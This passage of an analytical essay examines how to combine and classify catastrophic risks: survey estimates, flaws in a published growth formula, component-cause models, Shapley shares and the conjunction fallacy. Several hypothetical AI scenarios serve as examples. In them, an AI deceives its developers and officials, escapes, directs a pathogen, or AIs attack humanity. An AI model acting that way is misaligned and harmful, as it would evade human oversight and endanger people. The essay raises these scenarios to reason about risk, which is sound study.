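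The institute avoided the trouble with medians by first calculating the AI-related share of each respondent's total risk. The median share was 67 per cent with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress. This method is better than dividing one median by another, although the two happen to give the same answer for rapid progress.

A planner who wants a single figure from this survey has to estimate how likely rapid progress is. If rapid and slow progress were the only possibilities and equally likely, the risk of an AI-related catastrophe would be 6 per cent. The 15 per cent is a conditional estimate, not the experts' total. It also can't be used to judge whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, because the 20 per cent that the tournament's experts gave that year had no condition.

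The respondents also disagreed about what the question meant. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others saw nuclear war and pandemics as substantial dangers in their own right. Two people could expect the same disasters but report different shares for AI if only one of them attributed to AI a pandemic that began with AI-assisted research. The figure for all causes avoids this dispute because a combined disaster counts once, however people label it.

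### How much the rule for combining matters

When each cause could bring about the catastrophe on its own, the choice between adding their probabilities and multiplying the chances of avoiding each one usually matters little. With Ord's estimates for the individual risks, it changes the total by about one percentage point. By comparison, the tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of six on the probability of extinction, and months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind.

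The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later check on the tournament's short-term questions, found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so track records do not settle which group to believe. The wording of a question may matter more than either the group or its track record. In a survey of the general public, asking for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of a percentage lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it on them.

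Natural disasters are the only part of the total with a long record. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the human genus has survived, that they have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction in any year. That upper limit is equivalent to a little over 0.01 per cent a century, too little to affect any of the totals above. But the researcher Seth Baum has warned that the record can't show how natural hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern society. Hunter-gatherers, for example, did not depend on power grids. This figure is therefore also a single-cause estimate that may leave out a combined risk.

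### Shovelain and Turchin's formula

Shovelain and Turchin calculate their total instead of asking people to guess it. They start with *n* agents, meaning people or organisations with access to a dangerous technology, each of which has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year. Over *T* years the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nT*</sup>

This applies the rule for independent causes to every agent in every year. The exponent *nT* is the number of agents multiplied by the number of years. If 100 agents each carry a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk reaches about 10 per cent after a century and 95 per cent after 3,000 years.

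Those are long periods, and the alarming results appear only when the number of agents grows. Shovelain and Turchin assume that it grows as *e*<sup>0.5*t*</sup>, starting from one agent, and obtain a probability of 98.7 per cent after 20 years, but most of that figure comes from two errors.

One is the simplification described earlier, which multiplies the elapsed time by the final number of agents and so gives about 440,000 agent-years instead of 44,000. The paper also contains the correct formula, which multiplies together the chances of surviving each year. In a drafting note next to it, one of the writers asks why the product is necessary and why they can't just put the growing number of agents into the simple formula. The product is necessary because the simple formula exaggerates the number of agent-years tenfold.

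The growth rate is also wrong. Shovelain and Turchin say that the number of agents doubles every two years, but *e*<sup>0.5*t*</sup> doubles every 1.4 years. After 20 years, one agent would become 1,024 at the stated rate, but about 22,000 under the formula.

| Version of the model | Chance of a catastrophe by year 20 | Year in which it reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 98.7% | 19 |
| Two-year doubling, same formula | 19% | 27 |
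| Published growth, agent-years added up | 36% | 24 |
| Two-year doubling, agent-years added up | 3% | 33 |

The 98.7 per cent in the first row is Shovelain and Turchin's figure. The other rows are recalculations that do not appear in their paper. They also start with one agent and use a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000.

The corrections reduce the probability at year 20 from near-certainty to 3 per cent, but they delay near-certainty by only 14 years. Shovelain and Turchin's table uses 2030 as an illustrative date for year 20. On that calendar, the corrected model reaches 95 per cent in about 2043. Shovelain and Turchin were right that the result is not very sensitive to the starting values, since making each agent ten times less dangerous would delay the corrected curve by less than seven years.

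### What the exponential growth hides

The corrected result depends on the number of agents with access growing to about 100,000. If growth stopped in year 20, with 1,024 agents, the chance of a catastrophe would stay at about 1 per cent a year, and the cumulative probability would take a further 290 years to reach 95 per cent. A licensing system or a technical obstacle that kept small groups out would therefore matter far more than the exact value of *p*.

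The model also treats the agents as independent, which they may not be. Nobody knows whether a small group could cause a global catastrophe with these technologies. Suppose there is an even chance that no agent could, and that otherwise each agent has a yearly risk of 2 in 100,000. The average risk per agent is still 1 in 100,000, but where the corrected model gives a total of 95 per cent, the total is now just under 50 per cent, and adding agents cannot raise it above 50 per cent. The agents' risks are strongly correlated because if the catastrophe is impossible for one, it is impossible for all. The same rule applied to the three sufficient causes, but the effect is much larger here because there are so many agents.

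In another version of the model, the technology itself becomes more dangerous every year, and the chance of a catastrophe jumps from 2 per cent to near-certainty in less than a year. Most of the jump comes from the formula for each agent's yearly risk, which passes 100 per cent before the end of the third year. Shovelain and Turchin noticed the problem and ask in another drafting note whether they should write the formula so that it can't exceed 100 per cent. They should have done so, because a probability above 100 per cent has no meaning, and the jump is not evidence about the real world.

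### Several technologies at once

Shovelain and Turchin want to apply the formula to each technology and then combine the results. They write down a sum and then ask, "Is sum enough? Or we need (1- product)?" They also say the sum is correct if the risks are not mutually exclusive, which is backwards. A sum is exact when at most one of the catastrophes can happen, and independent risks need the 1 - product formula.

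The risks from two technologies can be added or, if they are independent, combined by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one and subtracting the result from 1. The two methods give nearly the same answer when the risks are low. If each technology has a risk of 1.4 per cent, the published figure for year 10, both methods give 2.8 per cent. By year 20 the published risk for each is 98.7 per cent. Adding then gives 197 per cent, which is impossible for a probability, while the second method gives 99.98 per cent.

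Ignoring interactions between technologies causes a larger error than adding their probabilities. In the corrected model with two technologies, AI and biotechnology each have a 2.9 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by year 20. Adding these gives 5.8 per cent, and treating them as independent gives 5.7. If AI also doubles the danger from every agent with access to biotechnology, the total rises to 8.5 per cent. The factor of two is invented, and the laboratory trial with novices was too small to confirm or rule out an effect of that size on practical tasks.

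A link of this kind is easy to add because it only changes the value of *p* for one technology. Disasters that are dangerous only together don't fit the formula. It gives the chance of at least one catastrophe, so an outbreak and a nuclear war that are each survivable add nothing to the calculated risk of extinction, even if they happen in the same year. Shovelain and Turchin mention an earlier suggestion that many agents might release many viruses at the same time, none catastrophic alone. To include that, they would have to estimate how often such releases overlap and how much worse the overlap makes them.

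## When is a combined scenario distinct from a single-cause one?

A combined scenario is distinct from a single-cause one if the catastrophe requires at least two of the dangers on the planner's list. This test is hard to apply because the same event can be classified in several ways. If an AI releases a pathogen that kills most of humanity, one planner may record the catastrophe under AI, another under biology and a third under combined causes. Anyone who adds up their figures will count the same catastrophe three times.

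Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe involving AI, 50 contain one involving an engineered pathogen, and 30 are in both groups because an AI uses the pathogen. Adding the two figures gives 150, which counts those 30 twice, since only 120 futures contain a catastrophe. But if AI specialists and biologists each leave those 30 to the other, the sum is only 90, and a quarter of the risk is missing.

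Published lists overlap in this way. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes the release of a biological weapon made with AI's help as an AI risk. It treats the AI model's capability as the hazard and the release as an event that follows from it. Chin admits that the choice of hazard is partly subjective and says this one matches what AI developers test. A biosecurity agency could just as reasonably treat the pathogen as the hazard.

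The World Academy of Art and Science summarises a December 2025 report by the Global Challenges Foundation that names five risks. Two of them are weapons of mass destruction and AI in military decision-making, so a nuclear war that began with an AI error would belong under both. This overlap is harmless in a list of topics to study, but anyone who assigns a probability to each risk and adds them up could count the same war twice.

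### Three tests

A planner could classify a catastrophe by what started it, what killed people, or which factor's removal would have prevented it, and these tests often give different results.

| Scenario | What started it | What killed people | What would have prevented it if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed pathogen | The AI | The pathogen | The AI, or the pathogen if the AI had no other weapon |
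| Nuclear war begun on a false AI warning | The warning | Blasts, fallout and famine | The weapons, or the AI if an older system would have avoided the error |
| Pandemic after a nuclear war | The war | Partly the war, partly the disease | Depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe |

Anyone looking for what started a disaster can nearly always go a step further back. The pathogen attack began with the AI's decision, but a company had earlier decided to deploy the AI, perhaps because a rival was catching up. A starting event may also not be enough to cause a disaster by itself. The false Soviet warning of 1983 did not lead to war because Petrov doubted it. A false AI warning would start a war only if missiles were ready to launch and officers believed the warning, and a planner who classifies the war as an AI disaster may overlook both conditions.

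The direct cause of death is usually easier to establish than who or what was behind it. Hospitals also need to know the direct cause, since doctors treat an infection the same way whether a terrorist or an AI released it. But if we classify catastrophes this way, AI would hardly ever count as the cause, because it does harm through something else. An AI-directed pathogen attack would count as purely biological, and a planner looking only at that label would have no reason to make AI safer.

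Removal is the most useful test for prevention, and it has a long history in medicine. The *Educational note* on types of causes quotes Abraham Lilienfeld's 1957 definition, under which a factor causes a disease if less exposure to it leads to less of the disease. The test is difficult to apply because the planner has to imagine what would have happened instead. For example, the AI might have used drones if it had no pathogen, or an older warning system might have misread the same signal if there had been no AI.

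The answer also depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is the death of 10 per cent of humanity. If a nuclear war kills 6 per cent and the epidemic that follows kills another 5, the scenario is combined, because neither would reach the threshold alone. If the war alone kills 12 per cent, it is a global catastrophe with or without the epidemic. But if the war and the epidemic together then cause human extinction, which neither would have done alone, the same events are both a single-cause global catastrophe and a combined extinction.

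Checking whether a catastrophe would still happen if one factor were removed can also classify too many scenarios as combined. Most pandemics would not become global without air travel, but nobody would call a pandemic a combined scenario involving aeroplanes. The planner has to decide in advance which dangers count as causes and treat everything else as background.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

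The removal test fails when more than one cause is sufficient for the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. If an AI has prepared both a pathogen and an army of drones, each able to kill everyone, removing either one would not prevent extinction. The test therefore implies that neither weapon caused the extinction, which is absurd.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with individual patients. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, describe people who have two sets of causes, each sufficient to produce a disease. These people would have fallen ill even without one of the sets. Researchers who compare exposed and unexposed people can therefore underestimate a cause's effect or miss it entirely.

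Asking when the harm occurs removes some of the confusion. If the pathogen kills everyone in March and the drones would have done so in June, the pathogen was the cause and the drones were a backup. Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, argues that one individual can experience two complete sufficient causes only if the outcome can happen more than once. Humanity can go extinct only once, so at most one of the two attacks can end in extinction. Poole also wants researchers to consider effects on when an outcome happens, not just whether it happens. In this example, removing the pathogen would have delayed extinction by three months. A delay of thirty years might have been enough to deal with the drones too.

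However, both attacks depend on the same AI, so removing it would prevent both. A planner therefore needs a way to record which causes are needed together and which can replace each other.

### Component causes

In a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976, a disease can have several sufficient causes, each of which is a set of component causes that produce the disease together. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that each set has to be minimal, meaning that it does not produce the disease if any component is missing. For example, drinking contaminated water is not enough to give someone cholera, because other factors must also be present. If contaminated water is part of every set that leads to cholera, it is a necessary cause.

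In the case of the AI with two weapons, the catastrophe has two sufficient causes. One consists of the AI and the pathogen, and the other of the AI and the drones, along with whatever background conditions each attack needs. The AI is necessary because it is in both sets, but either weapon could replace the other. A workable rule, then, is that a scenario is combined if the set that brings about the catastrophe contains two or more of the listed dangers. The AI-directed pathogen counts as combined even if drones were also available, because the AI could not have carried out that attack without the pathogen.

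The false warning also counts as a combined scenario, provided the older system would not have raised the alarm too, because the catastrophe then required both the AI's mistake and the warheads. A pandemic after a nuclear war is combined if the catastrophe required both. If the war made no difference to the disease or to the outcome, it was not one of the causes.

According to the *Educational note*, Rothman's definition of a cause covers anything that "initiates or permits" the sequence leading to the outcome. The AI that began the attack and the weak defences that allowed it to succeed are therefore both components, and it is a mistake to look for the "real" cause.

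The model and the removal test are useful for different questions. *Unraveling Causality*, a 2025 review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes asking "what if?" from asking why something happened. An official choosing a policy needs to know what would happen if it were adopted, while an investigator after a disaster wants to know which set of causes was complete.

Rothman's model is limited because several mechanisms often fit the same observed effect. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* therefore describes it as more useful for clarifying concepts than for drawing conclusions from data. Someone studying extinction has no data on the outcome, so the sets come from the planner's understanding of the technologies, and the classification is wrong if that understanding is wrong.

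### Shares above 100 per cent

When causes work together, the shares of harm that removing each one could prevent may add up to more than 100%. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, illustrate this with an imaginary group of 1,000 people, 35 of whom develop a disease. Smoking and asbestos together cause 21 of the cases, smoking without asbestos causes 9, asbestos without smoking causes 4, and 1 has some other cause.

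Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86 per cent. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 per cent (the paper gives 61, which appears to be a slip). These shares correctly add up to 157 per cent, because either measure alone would prevent the 21 joint cases, which therefore count towards both.

The same thing happens in the earlier example of a war and a pandemic that are each survivable but dangerous together, where the total risk of extinction was 0.232 per cent. If the war could not happen, only the 0.02 per cent risk from the pandemic would remain, a cut of about 91 per cent. Removing the pandemic would have the same effect, so the two shares add up to 183 per cent.

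People who forget this may draw the wrong conclusion from a single share. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives an example from breast cancer research, where the major known risk factors account for about 25 per cent of cases. Some writers have used this figure to imply that known causes have nothing to do with the other 75 per cent, which would follow only if each case had one cause.

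In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the AI-related share of catastrophic risk at 67 per cent, assuming rapid progress. Biosecurity and arms control could prevent more than the remaining third, because some of the AI-related catastrophes would also need a pathogen or a warhead.

A cause can become more or less important without itself changing. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that the strength of a component cause depends on how common the other components are. In the example, a future with a nuclear war has a 1.08 per cent chance of extinction because one in five such futures also has a pandemic. If better surveillance and vaccines made pandemics ten times rarer, that chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent, less than a fifth of its earlier value, even if nuclear arsenals stayed the same.

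### What a Shapley division settles

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners, and the same method can divide a risk among the events that contribute to it. The planner starts from a world in which neither event is possible, adds the events one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the risk. The war raises it by 0.02 percentage points if the planner adds it before the pandemic and by 0.212 points if the planner adds it after. The average is 0.116 points, and the pandemic's average is the same.

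| Measure | War | Pandemic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the other event were impossible | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Risk that removing the event would prevent | 0.212% | 0.212% | 0.424% |
| Shapley share | 0.116% | 0.116% | 0.232% |

Only the Shapley shares add up to the total, so they would be a fair basis for a pie chart or for dividing the cost of a shared programme between two agencies.

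Shapley shares are a poor guide to allocating funding because they understate the value of whichever programme comes first and overstate the value of the other. A programme that reliably prevented the war would reduce the risk by 0.212 percentage points, nearly twice the war's Shapley share. Preventing the pandemic after that would reduce it by only another 0.02 points.

The division also does not depend on which event leads to the other. If a war raises the chance of a pandemic from 20 to 50 per cent, it is responsible for three in five of the pandemics that accompany it. The total risk is then 0.526 per cent, as calculated earlier, but the Shapley shares are still half each, because removing either event would again leave a risk of 0.02 per cent.

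Finally, the shares depend on how the planner divides up the causes. Suppose a nuclear war requires both a false warning from an AI and missiles that are ready to launch, so each cause gets half. If the planner then adds an international crisis as a third necessary cause, each gets a third. AI's share falls from 50 to 33 per cent, although AI is no less dangerous.

If the only aim is to avoid double counting, the planner can use a simpler method and sort futures instead of causes, with one row for a war alone, one for a pandemic alone and one for both. In the example, these rows contain 0.016, 0.016 and 0.2 per cent, which add up to 0.232 per cent. No future appears twice, and the planner does not have to divide the risk from the combination between its causes. The table also shows that 86 per cent of the risk comes from the combination, while the equal Shapley shares do not show this. However,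 the number of rows grows quickly, and four dangers need 15.

### Classifying by what fails

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes a catastrophe by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it, rather than listing causes. Critical systems are those humanity needs to survive in its current form. They range from the stability of the physical environment, through the body's cells and organs, to food supply and health care.

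They treat spread separately because a local failure, such as a ruined harvest in one region, becomes a global catastrophe only if something carries it further, such as dust in the atmosphere, an organism that reproduces, a transport network or a computer worm. Ideas can spread too, for example when instructions for a dangerous technique circulate online.

Applied to the three test cases, the classification might look like this.

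| Scenario | Critical system | How the harm spreads | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed pathogen | The human body, then health care | Infection carried by travellers | Control of the AI, checks on biological work, outbreak response |
| Nuclear war begun on a false AI warning | Food production | Smoke in the atmosphere | Checks on the warning, time to decide, food reserves |
| Pandemic after a nuclear war | Food production and health care | Smoke, then infection among displaced people | Diplomacy, protection of hospitals, outbreak response |

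It no longer matters much whether the AI-directed pathogen counts as an AI risk or a biological one, because the table lists the failures on both sides. The table also shows what different disasters have in common. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nuclear wars could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so Avin and colleagues suggest planning for them together, for example by developing ways to produce food without normal sunlight.

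But the classification still relies partly on causes. Avin and colleagues name most of their eight example scenarios by cause, with separate entries for engineered pathogens and weaponised AI, so a pathogen made by an AI would need both entries. They filled in only the first two dimensions. A full table would have to divide each scenario by the exact failures behind it, which they thought would be difficult in practice. They point out, for example, that a pandemic due to poor monitoring of animal diseases calls for different policies from one due to a laboratory accident.

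The scheme contains no probabilities either, so it can't replace a calculation of total risk. Avin and colleagues warn that a policy doesn't deserve priority merely because it is relevant to several risks. Its cost and effectiveness still matter, as does the likelihood of each disaster.

### Six hazards, or ten that escalate

How scenarios are classified affects what governments prepare for. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gave each of RAND's six hazards its own chapter. This let specialists judge the evidence for each hazard separately, and the evidence on asteroids is very different from the evidence on AI. Several of these chapters describe how AI could amplify other hazards, and the final chapter discusses further interactions. For example, a severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and the shock of a very large asteroid impact might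 set off a supervolcano. RAND's 2025 study of extinction also examined threats one at a time.

Covering each hazard in a separate chapter can leave gaps. One of RAND's tables lists ways to respond to and recover from each hazard. The entry for pandemics includes faster development of medical treatments, but the entry for AI is "not applicable", on the grounds that the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Yet RAND lists pandemics among the risks that AI amplifies. People infected by an AI-designed virus would need the same treatments as anyone else, so the AI entry could have included some of the responses listed for pandemics.

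*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) started from individual hazards. It was written for the United Nations and the International Science Council, which had profiled 302 hazards, from floods to pesticides. The study used 254 responses from a survey of experts to find out which of these could grow into a global catastrophe. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought that it could. For flash floods, 38 thought they could and 39 thought they could not.

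The survey produced a list of ten hazards, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, antimicrobial resistance and infrastructure disruption. AI and climate change were missing from the original 302, so Stauffer and colleagues added them as processes that amplify other hazards. They then looked for features that escalating hazards share, such as exponential growth, effects that cross borders, and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. They hope that measures designed around these features would also work against hazards nobody has foreseen.

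Shared features are a good basis for planning, but the ten hazards overlap too much to be added up. A single nuclear war could count as armed conflict, nuclear agents, radiation agents and environmental degradation from conflict. The voting also has limits, since a hazard could qualify on as few as five responses. The list includes harmful algal blooms, which can damage fisheries and poison people but fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity.

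The most promising idea in the UN report is the "circuit breaker", an action that stops a disaster from growing. To find one, a planner needs to know where the growth can be interrupted, and it makes little difference whether the scenario is combined or single-cause. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) likewise criticises research on existential risk for "simplistic, threat-based models" and argues that it should learn from disaster research. Disaster researchers ask who is exposed to a hazard and how vulnerable they are, as well as how likely the hazard is. A planner who takes this approach to a pandemic after a nuclear war will examine the hospitals first and then the virus.

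### All-hazards planning

Emergency managers have long had to prepare without knowing which disaster will come. In all-hazards planning, they prepare what most disasters require, such as warnings, evacuation, shelter, medical care and a functioning government, and then add instructions for particular dangers. American federal plans have this structure, with a core plan and separate annexes. The 2022 law behind RAND's assessment also requires the government to supplement these plans with a strategy for catastrophic incidents and to test it in an exercise.

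This approach suits combined scenarios because it works even if planners have not correctly identified what caused the disaster or how many causes it had. Willis and colleagues note that evacuation plans for a small asteroid would also help near an erupting volcano or after a limited nuclear attack.

However, all-hazards planning mostly begins after something has gone wrong. An evacuation plan cannot stop a false warning from starting a war. Ordinary plans also assume that help will come from somewhere unaffected. Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed local, state and federal authorities in 2005 even though most of the United States was intact. After a global catastrophe, there might be no intact region to send help. Stauffer and colleagues therefore want central parts of government to deal with the worst risks, instead of adding them to the duties of emergency agencies.

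Frequent disasters could also take all the attention, since an agency that faces hurricanes every year has good reasons to prepare for them. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American infrastructure policy aimed at moving from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one. That could help with rare catastrophes if officials give proper weight to their severity, but it will make matters worse if they rank risks mainly by frequency.

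### Specialised or joint programmes

Some work is best left to specialists. The skills and equipment for deflecting an asteroid are almost useless against a virus, and a nuclear inspector needs different training from a virologist. A specialised programme also has a clear goal, so outsiders can tell whether it is succeeding. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, the Global Challenges Foundation's 2025 report contrasts the coordinated response to asteroids with a lack of comparable mechanisms elsewhere. The pandemic agreement of May 2025 is another specialised measure, and it can be useful against a pathogen that an AI helped to design whether or not it mentions AI.

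Combined scenarios can even strengthen the case for specialised programmes. If a catastrophe requires both a war and a pandemic, preventing either one would avert it, and governments can choose whichever is cheaper to prevent. In the example, a programme that dealt only with war would remove 91 per cent of the risk.

But the programme's staff might never know this. If they studied war in isolation, they would credit themselves with preventing a 0.02 per cent risk of extinction, less than a tenth of the true benefit. Somebody has to study the two dangers together, even if different people then work to prevent them.

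Joint programmes make most sense when one measure helps against several dangers and no single agency would pay for it. The obvious example is food production without normal sunlight, which would help after a volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption large enough to cause a volcanic winter at 1 in 6 per century, while RAND puts impacts by asteroids about 3 kilometres across at one in 10 million years. The volcanic risk alone might justify the expense, and the asteroid risk would add little to the case. Nuclear war could add a great deal, but estimates of its probability this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent.

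The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers alongside loss of control, so AI developers now assess risks that weapons experts used to assess. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab combines AI and biosecurity in one institution. Neither arrangement has existed long enough to show whether it prevents more harm than separate programmes would.

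For the AI-directed pathogen, the right division of effort between AI controls and biological defences depends on what else the AI could do. A terrorist group that needed both an AI's advice and laboratory materials would fail if it lacked one of them, so controls on either AI or biology could stop it. A superhuman AI with a choice of weapons might switch to another if it could not use biology. Biological defences would still be worth having against natural epidemics and human attackers, but only controls on the AI would protect against all of its weapons.

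## How can a detailed joint scenario be tested?

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. Every future in which an AI error starts a nuclear war that leads to a pandemic is also a future in which a nuclear war leads to a pandemic, so the longer scenario is at most as likely as the shorter one. Many people feel that the longer one is more likely because the AI error explains how the war could begin. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it.

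### Why detail is convincing

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 students a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent of the students chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Physicians made the same error despite their expertise. When they ranked a patient's likely symptoms, 91 per cent of their rankings put an unusual symptom plus a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

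The experiment closest to scenario planning took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave 0.14 per cent on average. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations, and gave 0.47 per cent on average, more than three times as high. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. Readers of a published scenario likewise have no simpler version to compare it with.

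Causal links seem to be much of what makes a detailed scenario persuasive. In another test, 58 per cent of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age of a second, unrelated man instead, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. A joint scenario consists largely of causal links, so its readers are especially likely to make this mistake.

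Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates don't show how often people go wrong in ordinary life. Some psychologists think that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". That can't be the whole explanation, because 65 per cent of the students who bet on dice for real money chose the option less likely to win.

Students made the error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. In a question about a health survey, 65 per cent made it when asked for percentages, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A planner can likewise ask experts how many of 1,000 possible futures contain each event.

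Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that relying on them to estimate probabilities could be "highly misleading".

### Five steps at 70 per cent

If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. Readers may be surprised that a scenario made up of likely steps is unlikely overall.

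This calculation can make a scenario look too unlikely. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gave him an overall chance of less than 2 per cent. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that after Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning gave him 25 per cent, while prediction markets gave him 74. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the estimate for the fifth should rise.

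One surprising election doesn't prove much, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable at the start. It objects to the assumption that the last two stages would still be as hard for a candidate who had passed the first four.

The correct rule is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of each later step *given the steps before it*. If those chances are 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent for the five steps, the whole story has a chance of about 41 per cent instead of 17.

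The chances rise like this when one underlying fact helps with several steps. An AI able to deceive its developers would probably also be good at deceiving officials. The chances fall when an early step destroys something that a later one needs. If a nuclear war cuts off the electricity, an AI will be less able to act afterwards, and 17 per cent may be too high. If the planner's 70 per cent figures already took the earlier steps into account, 17 per cent is right and the objection fails.

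The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. A cautious expert who never gives any step a probability above 80 per cent can give a five-step scenario at most 33 per cent, and the same scenario divided into ten steps at most 11 per cent. A critic can therefore make almost any scenario look improbable by dividing it into more steps.

### Many routes to the same end

A different reply is that the details of one story matter little if many other stories end the same way. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, accepts critics' objection to the very specific story in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He answers that an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent and might only need to be good enough at one dangerous thing, such as cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It wouldn't have to escape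 either, since its owners might release it for profit, out of trust or in desperation.

Sotala gives no probabilities, but if ten independent routes each had a 2 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 per cent. People may underestimate such a total because, as Tversky and Kahneman note, judging by scenarios makes a single chain of likely steps seem likelier than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways.

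Sotala's routes are not independent, because they all need an AI that acts against human interests. The invented figures below show what happens when ten routes depend on one shared condition and each still has a 2 per cent chance overall.

| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of each route if the condition holds | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No shared condition | 2% | 18% |
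| 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 4% | 50% | 4% |

In the last row, ten routes are hardly more dangerous than two. Small errors also add up across a long list. If each of ten independent routes has a true chance of 1 per cent and the planner estimates 2, the combined estimate is 18 per cent instead of just under 10.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts two well-known treatments of AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith models the catastrophe as requiring all of six conditions, while Nate Soares lists several conditions, any one of which could be enough. According to the entry, real disasters can mix the two. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* suggests one such mixture, in which many things must go wrong for any particular AI project to cause disaster, making it fairly unlikely, but there will be many projects. If each of fifty independent projects had a 1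 per cent chance of causing disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 40 per cent, though projects that copy one another's methods would not be independent.

The argument that AI could lead to catastrophe by many routes supports a general warning about AI, but any single scenario still has a 2 per cent chance, however many others there are.

### Listing the options

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, helps planners find the stories they would otherwise miss. The planner chooses a few variables, lists the options for each, and strikes out combinations that contradict themselves. A small example might have these four variables:

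| Variable | Options |
|---|---|
| Who starts it | A state, a small group, a misaligned AI |
| What does the damage | A pathogen, nuclear weapons, both |
| Industry afterwards | Working, collapsed |
| Ending | Recovery, permanent collapse, permanent control by AI |

There are 54 combinations. A small group has no nuclear arsenal, which rules out two of the nine pairings of actor and weapon. A permanent collapse doesn't fit with working industry, and permanent control by AI doesn't fit with collapsed industry, because the AI would have no power or spare parts. This rules out two of the six pairings of industry and ending. Combining the seven remaining pairings of actor and weapon with the four remaining pairings of industry and ending gives 28 scenarios.

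In one of the 28 scenarios, states fight a nuclear war, industry survives, and AI ends up in permanent control, perhaps because governments let it make decisions during the war. A planner who started with a rogue AI would probably not have come up with this scenario.

But a planner can delete too many scenarios. A small group might start a nuclear war without owning a warhead, for example by feeding false data to a warning system. If so, eight of the deleted scenarios are possible after all. The planner should write down the reason for each deletion so that others can dispute it. The remaining combinations are merely consistent, and some may be a thousand times as likely as others.

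Sotala's table of options works in a similar way, although he illustrates only four combinations and doesn't rule any out. In one, several fairly weak AIs attack humanity early. Each expects to fail but attacks anyway because a more capable AI might act first if it waits.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies AI risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended and whether several AI agents are involved, which gives 192 possible profiles. Chin describes attacks with AI-assisted weapons as linear and first-order, meaning that the harm follows directly from the attack. He also describes the harm as mostly limited to those directly involved, which is hard to accept for a contagious pathogen. If the attack set off a war, its profile would have to change, so a planner who reused the single-cause profile in a joint scenario would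 leave out the interaction between the attack and the war.

### Checking that the numbers fit

In cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, a planner asks experts how likely each event is and how much it would change the chances of the others. The answers often contradict one another.

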